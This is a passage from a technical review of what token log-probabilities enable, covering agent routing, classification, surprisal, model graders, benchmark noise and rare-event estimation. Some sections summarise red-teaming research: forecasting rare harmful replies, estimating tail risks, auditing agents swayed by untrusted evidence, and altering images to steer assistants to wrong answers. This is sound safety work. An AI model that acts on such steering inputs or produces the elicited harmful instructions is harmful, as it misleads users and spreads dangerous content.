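An agent works through many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the task. In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a small open-weight model takes each step unless a router predicts that it will fail. If so, a larger and more expensive model takes over. The router uses 15 numbers, including the small model's token entropy and log-probabilities, the variety among five candidate actions, and scores from a verifier, a program that checks each action with tests or simple rules.

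Hemadri and colleagues removed the entropy inputs to imitate a service that hides log-probabilities. In another version, they replaced those inputs with an entropy computed from the verifier's scores for the five candidates. The table shows success rates averaged over four small models.

| Benchmark | All inputs | No entropy | Entropy from verifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python programming) | 93.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
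| TextWorld (household tasks described in text) | 98.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 93.3% | 90.9% | 92.8% |

The paper gives two figures for the full router on HumanEval+, 93.3% and 94.3%, and the half-point loss on that benchmark is smaller than the difference between them. Routing also had little effect there. The small models succeeded 91.9% of the time on their own, and the router called the larger model in less than 1% of steps.

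The harm from removing entropy is clearer on TerminalBench, because the calibration error of the router's predictions also rose, from 0.162 to 0.238. The verifier may explain the difference. On HumanEval+ it runs the code, and its scores separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.856. On TerminalBench it only reads the terminal's output, and the AUROC was 0.508, so the router had little useful information besides entropy. However, the router without entropy also called the larger model less often, in 25.6% of steps instead of 33.9%, so the lower success rate came with a lower cost. The substitute entropy recovered most of the loss, but the reason is unclear because the paper gives two figures for how often that version called the larger model, 27.1% and 33.1%.

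Entropy alone was not enough either. A router that used only a token-entropy threshold never called the larger model on TextWorld, so its success rate stayed at the small models' 64.6%. In a separate test with one small model, Hemadri and colleagues blanked the entropy inputs to a trained router without retraining it, and success on TextWorld fell from 98.3% to 62.6%. A provider that withdraws log-probabilities could therefore break systems built around them, even where a system designed without them would work almost as well.

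Repeated sampling multiplies the calls an agent makes at every step, so ten samples at each of 30 steps take 300 calls instead of 30. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, concludes that asking the model to state its confidence is the only practical approach for agents on closed interfaces. A trained estimator such as Pinocchio could be an alternative, since it needs neither log-probabilities nor extra samples, but its AUROC was only 0.53 when Hayes and colleagues applied it to individual reasoning steps.

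Stated confidence can also separate causes of uncertainty that a token probability mixes together. Matsnev's prompt asks the agent how sure it is of its next action and, separately, whether the user's request is complete. An agent asked to find a shirt may be unsure because the user gave no size, in which case it should ask for one. Matsnev tested this on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, and scored the agent's decisions about when to ask by F1, which combines precision and recall. The separate ratings improved that score by 73% over a prompt that asked for a single confidence value.

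### Filtering reasoning traces

Confidence scores can also reduce the computation needed to reach a correct answer. Accuracy on hard problems is often improved by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. With log-probabilities, a program can drop the chains with the lowest confidence scores before counting answers. It can also stop generating a chain when the model's confidence in recent tokens falls too low. Wang and Zhang cite *Deep Think with Confidence* (DeepConf) as an example of using uncertainty to adjust how much a model reasons.

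Suppose four of ten chains end in the correct sum, 12, and six end in 15. A vote over all ten returns 15. If the program drops the five least confident chains, and four of those had ended in 15, then 12 wins by three votes to two. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the filter would only make the vote noisier, because fewer chains would be counted.

Filtering therefore needs a score that separates right from wrong reasoning chains on the same question. Most published AUROCs measure how well a score separates answers to different questions, so they are only indirect evidence that a filter will work. Averaging over the whole chain is probably also a poor way to score it.

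A program can use text-only scores to choose among finished answers. Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to pick one of three models' answers to each question and got 67.4% right, which they report as a 5.4% improvement on always using the best model. But all three models had to finish their answers first. A text-only program can save some computation by stopping once enough samples agree, since three matching answers decide a vote of five, but this doesn't shorten any individual chain.

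### Cost, delay and adequate substitutes

If an interface returns log-probabilities, scoring an answer from those of its own tokens requires no extra calls and adds almost no delay. Asking the model to state its confidence adds a few tokens to the same call, or one short call. A trained estimator adds a fraction of a second but requires a machine to run it and some labelled answers to check it. Generating five samples costs about five times as much as generating one, but they can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the cost. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the ten pairs of replies, each in both directions.

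Sampling is an adequate substitute for log-probabilities on multiple-choice questions if the developer can make around 20 calls per question, which is probably impractical for a classifier that handles millions of messages. For short factual questions, asking the model for the probabilities of candidate answers takes one call and did about as well as five-sample semantic entropy. For long reasoning problems, a trained estimator seems to work better than log-probabilities, though most of the evidence comes from one set of experiments. Log-probabilities are hardest to replace in agents that lack a good verifier and in filters that act while the model is still writing.

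Even with a good score, reviewers may have to check many answers. In Hayes and colleagues' test set, where about half the answers were wrong, reviewers would have had to check 79% of all answers, starting with Pinocchio's lowest-scoring ones, to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

### Confident errors

None of these scores reliably catches an error that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a false date from its training data, it may give that date with a probability of 0.99. The log-probability is close to zero, and the semantic entropy is also close to zero because nearly all the samples agree. P(True) and stated confidence come from the same model, so they are likely to repeat the mistake.

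A separately trained estimator can catch some of these errors because it was trained on many models' mistakes, but it makes errors of its own. Pinocchio scored 48 of the 1,953 test answers above 0.9 although they were wrong. Many of these answers described an image plausibly but incorrectly. In a subset of medical and scientific questions, 4.1% of the answers that scored above 0.9 were wrong.

Catching the remaining errors takes evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running the code or looking up the date. A second model can help if it makes different mistakes, and Wang and Zhang cite work in which agreement with even a weaker model added useful information. But when Hayes and colleagues compared larger models' answers with five samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, the level of agreement had an AUROC of 0.466, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. If the smaller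 model can't answer the question, its disagreement is weak evidence of an error.

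## Scoring given text: classification, grammar tests and grading

Users can also use log-probabilities to score text they supply, such as classifier labels, the sentences of a grammar test or the points on a grading scale. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate.

### Choosing between two labels

Suppose a developer wants to sort messages into "spam" and "safe". The prompt contains the message and ends where the label should go. For one message, the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.40. The other 0.30 goes to tokens such as "This", which would begin a full sentence. The log-probabilities of the labels are −1.20 and −0.92, so the developer's program picks "safe". Dividing by the labels' total of 0.70 gives probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) compares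 this step to a forced-choice experiment. The division keeps the order of the labels but discards the probability of every other reply.

"Safe" may have scored higher only because it is the more common word. The developer can check by replacing the message with "N/A" and scoring the labels again. If "spam" now gets 0.10 and "safe" still gets 0.40, the real message tripled the probability of "spam" and left "safe" unchanged. Subtracting the second set of log-probabilities from the first gives 1.10 for "spam" and 0 for "safe", which corresponds to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the message is now classified as spam. Katz credits a correction of this kind, called contextual calibration, to Zhao and colleagues (2021). It can overcorrect if most messages really are safe, because some of the model's bias towards "safe" was then justified.

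Labels with different numbers of tokens also need one of the length corrections described earlier, with the same drawbacks. The simplest solution is to choose single-token labels, as Katz did for verbal scales.

The developer then needs a threshold. If blocking a genuine message does nine times as much harm as delivering spam, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) from blocking and p from delivering, where p is the probability of spam. Blocking does less expected harm only when p is above 0.9, so this message should go through. This calculation assumes that p is calibrated. With enough labelled messages, the developer can skip the calculation and pick the threshold that gives the best trade-off on those messages, which only requires the scores to rank well. The developer can't adjust the threshold if the classifier returns only a label.

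OpenAI suggests classifying text automatically when the label's probability is above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Its own example shows why the threshold needs testing. OpenAI asked GPT-4o whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer two questions that the article only partly covered. GPT-4o answered "False" for one and "True" for the other, each with a probability above 99%, so even a 99% threshold would have sent neither to a person.

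### Labels missing from the top-k list

A top-k list may leave out some of the labels. OpenAI had a model sort headlines into four categories and requested the top two tokens. For a headline about a mayor's transport plan, these were "Politics" and "Polit", a fragment of the same word, so the list omitted the other three categories. The omission didn't matter, because "Polit" had a log-probability of −16 and any token off the list must be at least as unlikely.

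The missing value matters more when probability is spread out. In the spam example, suppose the top three tokens after "N/A" are "safe" at 0.40, "This" at 0.25 and "There" at 0.15. The developer knows only that "spam" has at most 0.15. After the correction, the probability that the real message is spam could be anything from 0.67 to nearly 1, so the developer can't tell whether it exceeds the 0.9 threshold. Labels of several tokens are also a problem, because the list shows a label's second token only if the model generated the first. Prompt scoring avoids both problems.

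Spelling variants also split a label's probability. "Spam", "spam" and "spam" with a space before it are different tokens, so a program should add their probabilities. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, describe how to do this with an incomplete list of token probabilities. They altered the images in homework questions to steer AI assistants towards chosen wrong answers, and needed a cautious estimate of how often each assistant would give the chosen letter. They added the probabilities of all accepted variants and counted any missing variant as zero. The sum is never too high, provided the interface has not rescaled the listed probabilities to sum to 1. An underestimate suited their purpose, but a classifier comparing two labels also needs an upper limit on the rival label's probability.

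Braun and colleagues based their final estimates on text alone, asking each question 30 times, because providers differ in what they return. Even 30 hits out of 30 showed with 95% confidence only that the probability was above about 0.90.

### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Linguists use the same comparison to test what a model has learned about grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. If the log-probabilities are −18.2 and −22.5, the grammatical version is about 74 times as likely. A single sentence's log-probability is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because a correct sentence with rare words can score below an incorrect one with common words. Pairing reduces this problem by keeping the topic and nearly all the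 words the same. BLiMP, a widely used English test, contains 67,000 such pairs.

Psychologists use the negative log-probability of each word, called its surprisal:

S(w) = −log P(w | preceding words)

After "The archer released the", a word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 1.39, and one with probability 0.0001 has a surprisal of 9.21. Hale proposed in 2001 that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. Katz cites studies that link surprisal to reading times, eye movements and electrical responses in the brain, and notes that the relationship is still debated.

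Testing such a theory requires the surprisal of the words that participants read, whether or not the model would have produced them. Michaelov and colleagues describe a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with *leaves* or with *water*. Both endings are unlikely, but only the first makes physical sense, and a model's top prediction doesn't show whether it distinguishes them. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returned probabilities for tokens of the user's choice. Both of those models have been withdrawn, so this research mostly relies on open-weight models.

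### Measuring probabilities or asking the model

A researcher without these values could instead ask the model which sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether this gives the same result as measuring probabilities directly. They used three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They tested each model on four tasks, using direct measurement and three styles of prompt.

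| Task | Direct measurement | What the prompts asked |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | Probability of the true last word | Which word is likely to come next |
| Choose the plausible ending | Probability of *arrow* against *interview* after "The archer released the" | Which of the two words is likelier |
| Judge one sentence | Probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair | Whether this sentence is good English, yes or no |
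| Compare two sentences | The same | Which sentence is better English, 1 or 2 |

Direct measurement nearly always did best. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better with one of the prompts. For every model that performed above chance, prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one. Direct measurement and prompting also agreed less on individual items as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

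Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. Other researchers had used prompts to argue that models lack linguistic knowledge. Dentella and colleagues, for example, inferred from GPT-3's judgements that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy compare the difference between knowing grammar and answering questions about it to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences.

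Direct measurement can also underestimate a model. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, where GPT-3.5 compared sentences, direct measurement was right about 60% of the time and the prompts about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may score isolated Chinese sentences poorly and do better after a prompt in Chinese.

The experiment also used token probabilities in both conditions. For the prompts, Hu and Levy read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or of "1" and "2", so they did not test written replies, which are all a text-only user receives. They excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4, which did not provide token probabilities, and the six models they tested are far weaker than current ones. Later work cited by Michaelov and colleagues suggests that asking models directly about grammar favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned ones. If so, current models may do well on such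 questions. It would also mean that comparing a closed model's answers with those of a small open one exaggerates the difference in their grammatical competence.

### Surprisal curves

Katz extends minimal pairs to rating scales. The prompt describes a scale, such as 1 to 5 for how strongly a sentence expresses a cause, and stops just before the number. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the entropy over the numbers measures how uncertain that rating is. The method takes one pass through the network, while a written answer with brief reasoning might require generating 50 to 100 tokens.

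Katz tested four open-weight Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On 100 sentences, the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly between causal and non-causal 77% of the time, and its rating fell on the correct side of the scale's midpoint 89% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the two-way choice. Always choosing "non-causal" would have scored 63%, since 63 of the sentences were non-causal.

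The curves were sensitive to the scale used. Given 30 pairs of figurative and literal passages, the 14-billion-parameter base model rated the figurative one higher in 95% of pairs on a five-point scale, against 67% for its instruction-tuned version. Katz suggests that instruction tuning may distort the probabilities, but the evidence is weak because the two models scored 70% and 68% on a nine-point scale. Entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous sentences, but the smallest model sometimes gave wrong answers with low entropy, as when it failed to recognise a software "bug" as technological.

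### Graders that average over scores

Developers often use one model to grade the output of another. If the grader writes a whole number from 1 to 5, many texts get the same mark. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominated and that models usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. They replaced the written mark with an average weighted by probability:

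score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ

Suppose the grader gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3, and gives another a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 2 with probability 0.3. The most likely mark is 3 for both, but the averages are 3.3 and 2.7.

GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 for each of four criteria, or 80 per summary, and used the frequencies of the scores instead. For GPT-3.5 they used the token probabilities. They compared the scores with human ratings of summaries by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

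| Grader | Source of the weights | Spearman correlation, most likely score | Spearman correlation, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Token probabilities | 0.346 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4 | 20 samples | 0.502 | 0.514 |

The gain was smaller for GPT-4, but the comparison can't show whether sampling noise or the stronger model was responsible. Weighting lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 0.446 to 0.418 on another rank measure, Kendall's tau. Liu and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the unweighted scores contained many ties, which raised their tau. Sampling was thus a workable replacement, though averaging may have added little for GPT-4. Even with sampling, GPT-4 was not an impartial grader, since it rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by human writers even where human judges preferred the human ones.

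Safety researchers use the same average on finer scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o grades how harmful and how coherent a model's replies are, from 0 to 100. A 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34. A top-20 list can cover at most 20 of the 101 possible scores. If the listed scores have a total probability of 0.9, the program must divide by 0.9, or the result will be too low. The average also doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are, because a grader that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100 gives the same score as one that puts all of it on 50.

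If the grader reasons before it gives a score, sampling complete gradings has an advantage over reading the final score's probabilities, because it also captures how the score varies with the reasoning.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. But an instruction-tuned model may not begin its reply with a letter. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.03 and "A" 0.02. Researchers would record C, which has 60% of the combined probability of A and C, but the model may well write "Sure, the answer is A".

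In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in six chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family and Mistral. They trained a classifier to identify the option given in each written reply, then compared that option with the first-token choice. The table shows the results for four of the models on MMLU.

| Model | Choices that disagreed | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
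|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy but disagree on individual questions. For Mistral, they gave different answers a tenth of the time, though their accuracy differed by only 0.4 points. For Llama 2 7B, they disagreed 66% of the time on 414 survey questions about public issues, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion.

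Telling the model to start with a letter reduced the disagreement between first-token and written answers for five of the six models on the survey questions. Including an example in the prompt could increase it. When the example's answer was C, the first-token method chose C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options ten times, and written answers were more consistent than first-token answers for five models. Refusals may explain some of this consistency, since a model that refuses every time counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question, except in a Mistral model whose two answers usually matched.

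These models are old, and disagreement generally fell with size, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current models. Disagreement can still arise when a reply opens with something other than the answer, as it does when a model reasons first. A researcher can check for this by adding up the probabilities of the option letters before rescaling them. In the "Sure" example they total at most 0.10, so the comparison is between replies the model will rarely give.

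Written answers are the right measure of what users will encounter, such as a model's accuracy as an assistant, its refusals or the opinions it expresses. First-token probabilities can replace them only if the answer letters receive nearly all the probability and a sample of written replies agrees. Surprisal and minimal-pair studies examine the probabilities themselves, and asking the model for a written judgement tests its separate ability to answer questions about language. Developers of classifiers and graders can use whichever score agrees better with labelled examples or human ratings, even if it doesn't match what the model would have written.

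## Evaluation noise, rare behaviour and the influence of inputs

Evaluators often want to know how frequently a model does something, such as answering a question correctly or complying with a harmful request. With text alone, they have to repeat the request many times and count how often it happens. Log-probabilities can sometimes give the frequency directly, which saves the most work when the behaviour is rare.

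### The cost of counting

If a model gives a certain reply with probability p, the share of that reply in n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, e, and solving for n gives the number of samples required:

n = (1 − p) / (p · e²)

| Probability p | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
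| 0.001 | 99,900 |
| 0.00001 | about 10 million |

For rare replies, the formula amounts to sampling until about 1/e² cases have turned up, or 100 cases for a relative error of 10%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest about a million samples to estimate a probability of 0.00001. That would yield around ten cases and a relative error of 32%. If 10,000 samples contain no cases, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0003.

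Prompt scoring gives the probability of a specified reply in one pass, and a probability of one in a billion takes no longer to compute than one of 0.5. To find the probability of getting any of several specified replies, the evaluator adds their probabilities, leaving out any reply that begins with another one on the list, because the shorter reply's probability already includes it.

Calculating an output's probability from log-probabilities works for short outputs that the evaluator can write down in advance. It fails when the behaviour can take many forms, because one harmful sentence may account for only a tiny part of the probability of all harmful replies. As explained earlier, it also fails when the model reasons before it replies. Sampling works in both cases if a person or program can judge the finished replies.

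### Noise in benchmark scores

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If xᵢ is the model's expected score on question i and σᵢ² is the variance of its score over repeated answers to that question, the average over n questions has variance

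Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is the variance between questions, and E[σ²] is the average variance between sampled answers to the same question. If the marks are 0 or 1 and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, then xᵢ is pᵢ and σᵢ² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In Miller's example, these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between samples is 1/6. Averaging K answers per question divides only the variance between samples by K. Scoring each question by the probability of the right answer token removes that variance entirely.

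| Scoring method | Variance between questions | Variance between samples | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 0.083 | 0.167 | 1.58 points |
| Average of 4 answers | 0.083 | 0.042 | 1.12 points |
| Average of 10 answers | 0.083 | 0.017 | 1.00 points |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.083 | 0 | 0.91 points |

An evaluator who sampled one answer per question would need 3,000 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.91 points. Using log-probabilities instead works only if the model answers in its first token, so Miller recommends repeated sampling for tests that involve a chain of reasoning.

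Setting the temperature to zero also removes the variation between samples, but Miller advises against it. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of probabilities, a temperature of zero turns every probability above 0.5 into 1 and every probability below 0.5 into 0. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than before, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score would also change, from 67% to 75%.

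Sampling noise matters more when evaluators compare two models on the same questions. Much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers each question ten times instead of once. By the same formula, using token probabilities would reduce it to 6.6 points.

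Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from sampling and from the choice of questions for many pairs of models, and found that sampling usually contributed more. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to sampling. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it was about a sixth. Models reason or take many steps on such tasks, so token probabilities can't remove the sampling noise, and evaluators have to pay for repeated runs.

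Developers of new models can also use log-probabilities to score a reference solution instead of checking the model's own. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It divided the spread of scores between models by how much a model's score fluctuated near the end of training. Scoring the reference solution raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a Python test. Small models solve few of these problems, so their pass rates barely differ, but a better model still gives the reference solution a higher probability.

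The improvement also helped with decisions about training data. On MBPP, ranking two 150-million-parameter models by the probability they gave the reference program predicted the ranking of their 1-billion-parameter counterparts 95% of the time, up from 68% with pass rates. This probability is useful during development, but it does not measure how often a model succeeds, because a model can write a working program that differs from the reference.

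### Forecasting rare harmful behaviour

A test with 1,000 prompts can miss a failure that appears once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour being studied. This shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure, even if the model refused when tested.

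The forecast uses the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the score exceeded by one prompt in n should rise roughly linearly with log n. Researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

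If the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line forecast shrinks it by a third again with each further factor of ten in rarity, which gives probabilities of about 0.002 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 0.017 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. Measuring the starting probabilities to within 10% by sampling would take about 100 million replies for the first and 1 million for the second. With log-probabilities, each takes one pass through the model if the behaviour is a fixed output.

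In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that Claude models would respond with a fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, or a key word within that sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

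These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-based forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

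They also forecast the probability of at least one failure if the model replies once to each prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 0.63, although no single prompt looks dangerous. Forecasts of this overall probability from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

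Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The highest probabilities often followed a straight line here too, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the maximum would exceed 0.5. This supports the method, but the experiment took about a million replies, and 100 samples per prompt can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁶.

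The forecasts have mainly been tested on prompts from the same source as the test set and on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Real users may change their prompts after seeing what works. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

### Rare behaviour with many possible wordings

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, combine sampling with log-probabilities to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

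estimate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge program classifies reply xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of that reply, and Q is the altered model's. If 100 of 1,000 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.0001. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match estimates from ordinary sampling.

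The calculation requires the original model's probability for text that another model wrote, so a top-k list is not enough. For a reasoning model, it would also require the probabilities of the reasoning, though Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer directly. Their method also requires the weights, because it creates the altered version by changing the model's internal activations. They suggest that later methods might need only the ability to write the start of the model's reply and see its output distribution.

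Their experiments show that testing a single reply per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one reply that the judge marked as harmful. Judging errors could account for part of that increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rephrasing one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a whole topic.

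Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals, copies partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drops some of the others. Each partial reply carries a weight, which the program adjusts so that the final estimate is unbiased. This correction doesn't use log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to judge which partial replies are heading towards the event, so an interface that returns only text and log-probabilities wouldn't support this version of the method.

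### Measuring the influence of part of a prompt

Log-probabilities can also show which parts of a prompt affect a model's answer. The researcher removes one part, x, and measures the change in the log-probability of a chosen answer, y:

influence of x = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without x)

Suppose an email agent has to send a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains her address from the company directory and an outdated address from an old note. The agent gives the correct address a probability of 0.95 with the full prompt, 0.60 without the directory entry and 0.99 without the old note. The directory entry therefore has an influence of 0.46 and the note −0.04. At temperature 0, the agent writes the correct address with all three prompts, so the text shows no difference. With sampling at temperature 1, the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 would reach twice its standard error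 only after about 140 replies to each prompt.

Removing one part at a time can be misleading if parts overlap. If the directory entry appeared twice, removing either copy alone might change nothing, so both would seem irrelevant. Researchers can test combinations of parts instead, but a prompt with eight parts has 256 combinations.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, used this approach to test whether agents rely on information they aren't authorised to use. They built 450 tasks, each with eight removable pieces of evidence, and examined the agent's choice of tool and two of the tool's settings. Their score adds up the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), of the tokens in the correct choice, where q is a token's probability. Log-odds are more sensitive than log-probabilities when q is close to 1. As q rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the log-odds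 rise by 1.65 and the log-probability by only 0.04.

In one test of four open-weight models, researchers added a statement to the prompt and changed only the label that described its source as trusted or untrusted. A statement in favour of a wrong choice lowered the correct choice's score by 2.08 on average when labelled trusted and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. Statements labelled untrusted therefore still affected the models' scores, but less than those labelled trusted.

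The effect on actions was smaller. With a fifth model included, changing the label on a misleading statement altered the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% for statements that supported the correct choice. Relabelling a misleading statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% wrong.

Liao and colleagues also removed a piece of valid evidence and checked whether unauthorised information then determined the model's choice. In one task, the user had asked for two bags on a flight and an old preference specified four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full prompt, four without the user's request, and two again when the old preference was also removed. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often deployed agents make such mistakes.

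Liao and colleagues could run only a weaker test on closed models, because the interfaces to those models don't return the probability of a choice supplied by the researcher. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether a proposed choice was supported, and measured log P(yes) − log P(no) at the first token, with and without the unauthorised evidence. They compared cases where the open-weight results had shown high involvement of such evidence with cases where they had shown low involvement.

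| Model | Average change, low-involvement cases | Average change, high-involvement cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.98 | 3.69 |
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 1.41 |

Only GPT-4o-mini reacted more strongly in the high-involvement cases. GPT-4o's result has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may depend on different evidence from the open-weight models, or a yes-or-no question may not capture what influences its actions. Deciding between them would require the probability of the action itself. The other closed services that Liao and colleagues tried either rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned no usable ones.

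### Questions that need activations or weights

Removing part of a prompt can show that the part affects the output, but not how the network uses it. In the email example, the agent may have chosen the address because it came from the directory, a reliable source, or simply because it was nearest the end of the prompt. Further changes to the prompt could test these explanations, but different internal computations can produce the same log-probabilities. Interpretability researchers therefore examine activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute as it processes text. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys methods that need access to activations.

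| Method | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Break activations down into features that people can try to interpret | Activations from many texts |
| Probes | Predict a property, such as whether an answer is a hallucination, from activations | Activations and labelled examples |
| Steering vectors | Add a direction to the activations and observe how behaviour changes | The ability to change activations during a run |
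| Patching | Replaces activations with those from another run to locate the cause of a behaviour | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| Gradient-based attribution | Calculates how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input | Gradients, which the software computes using the weights |

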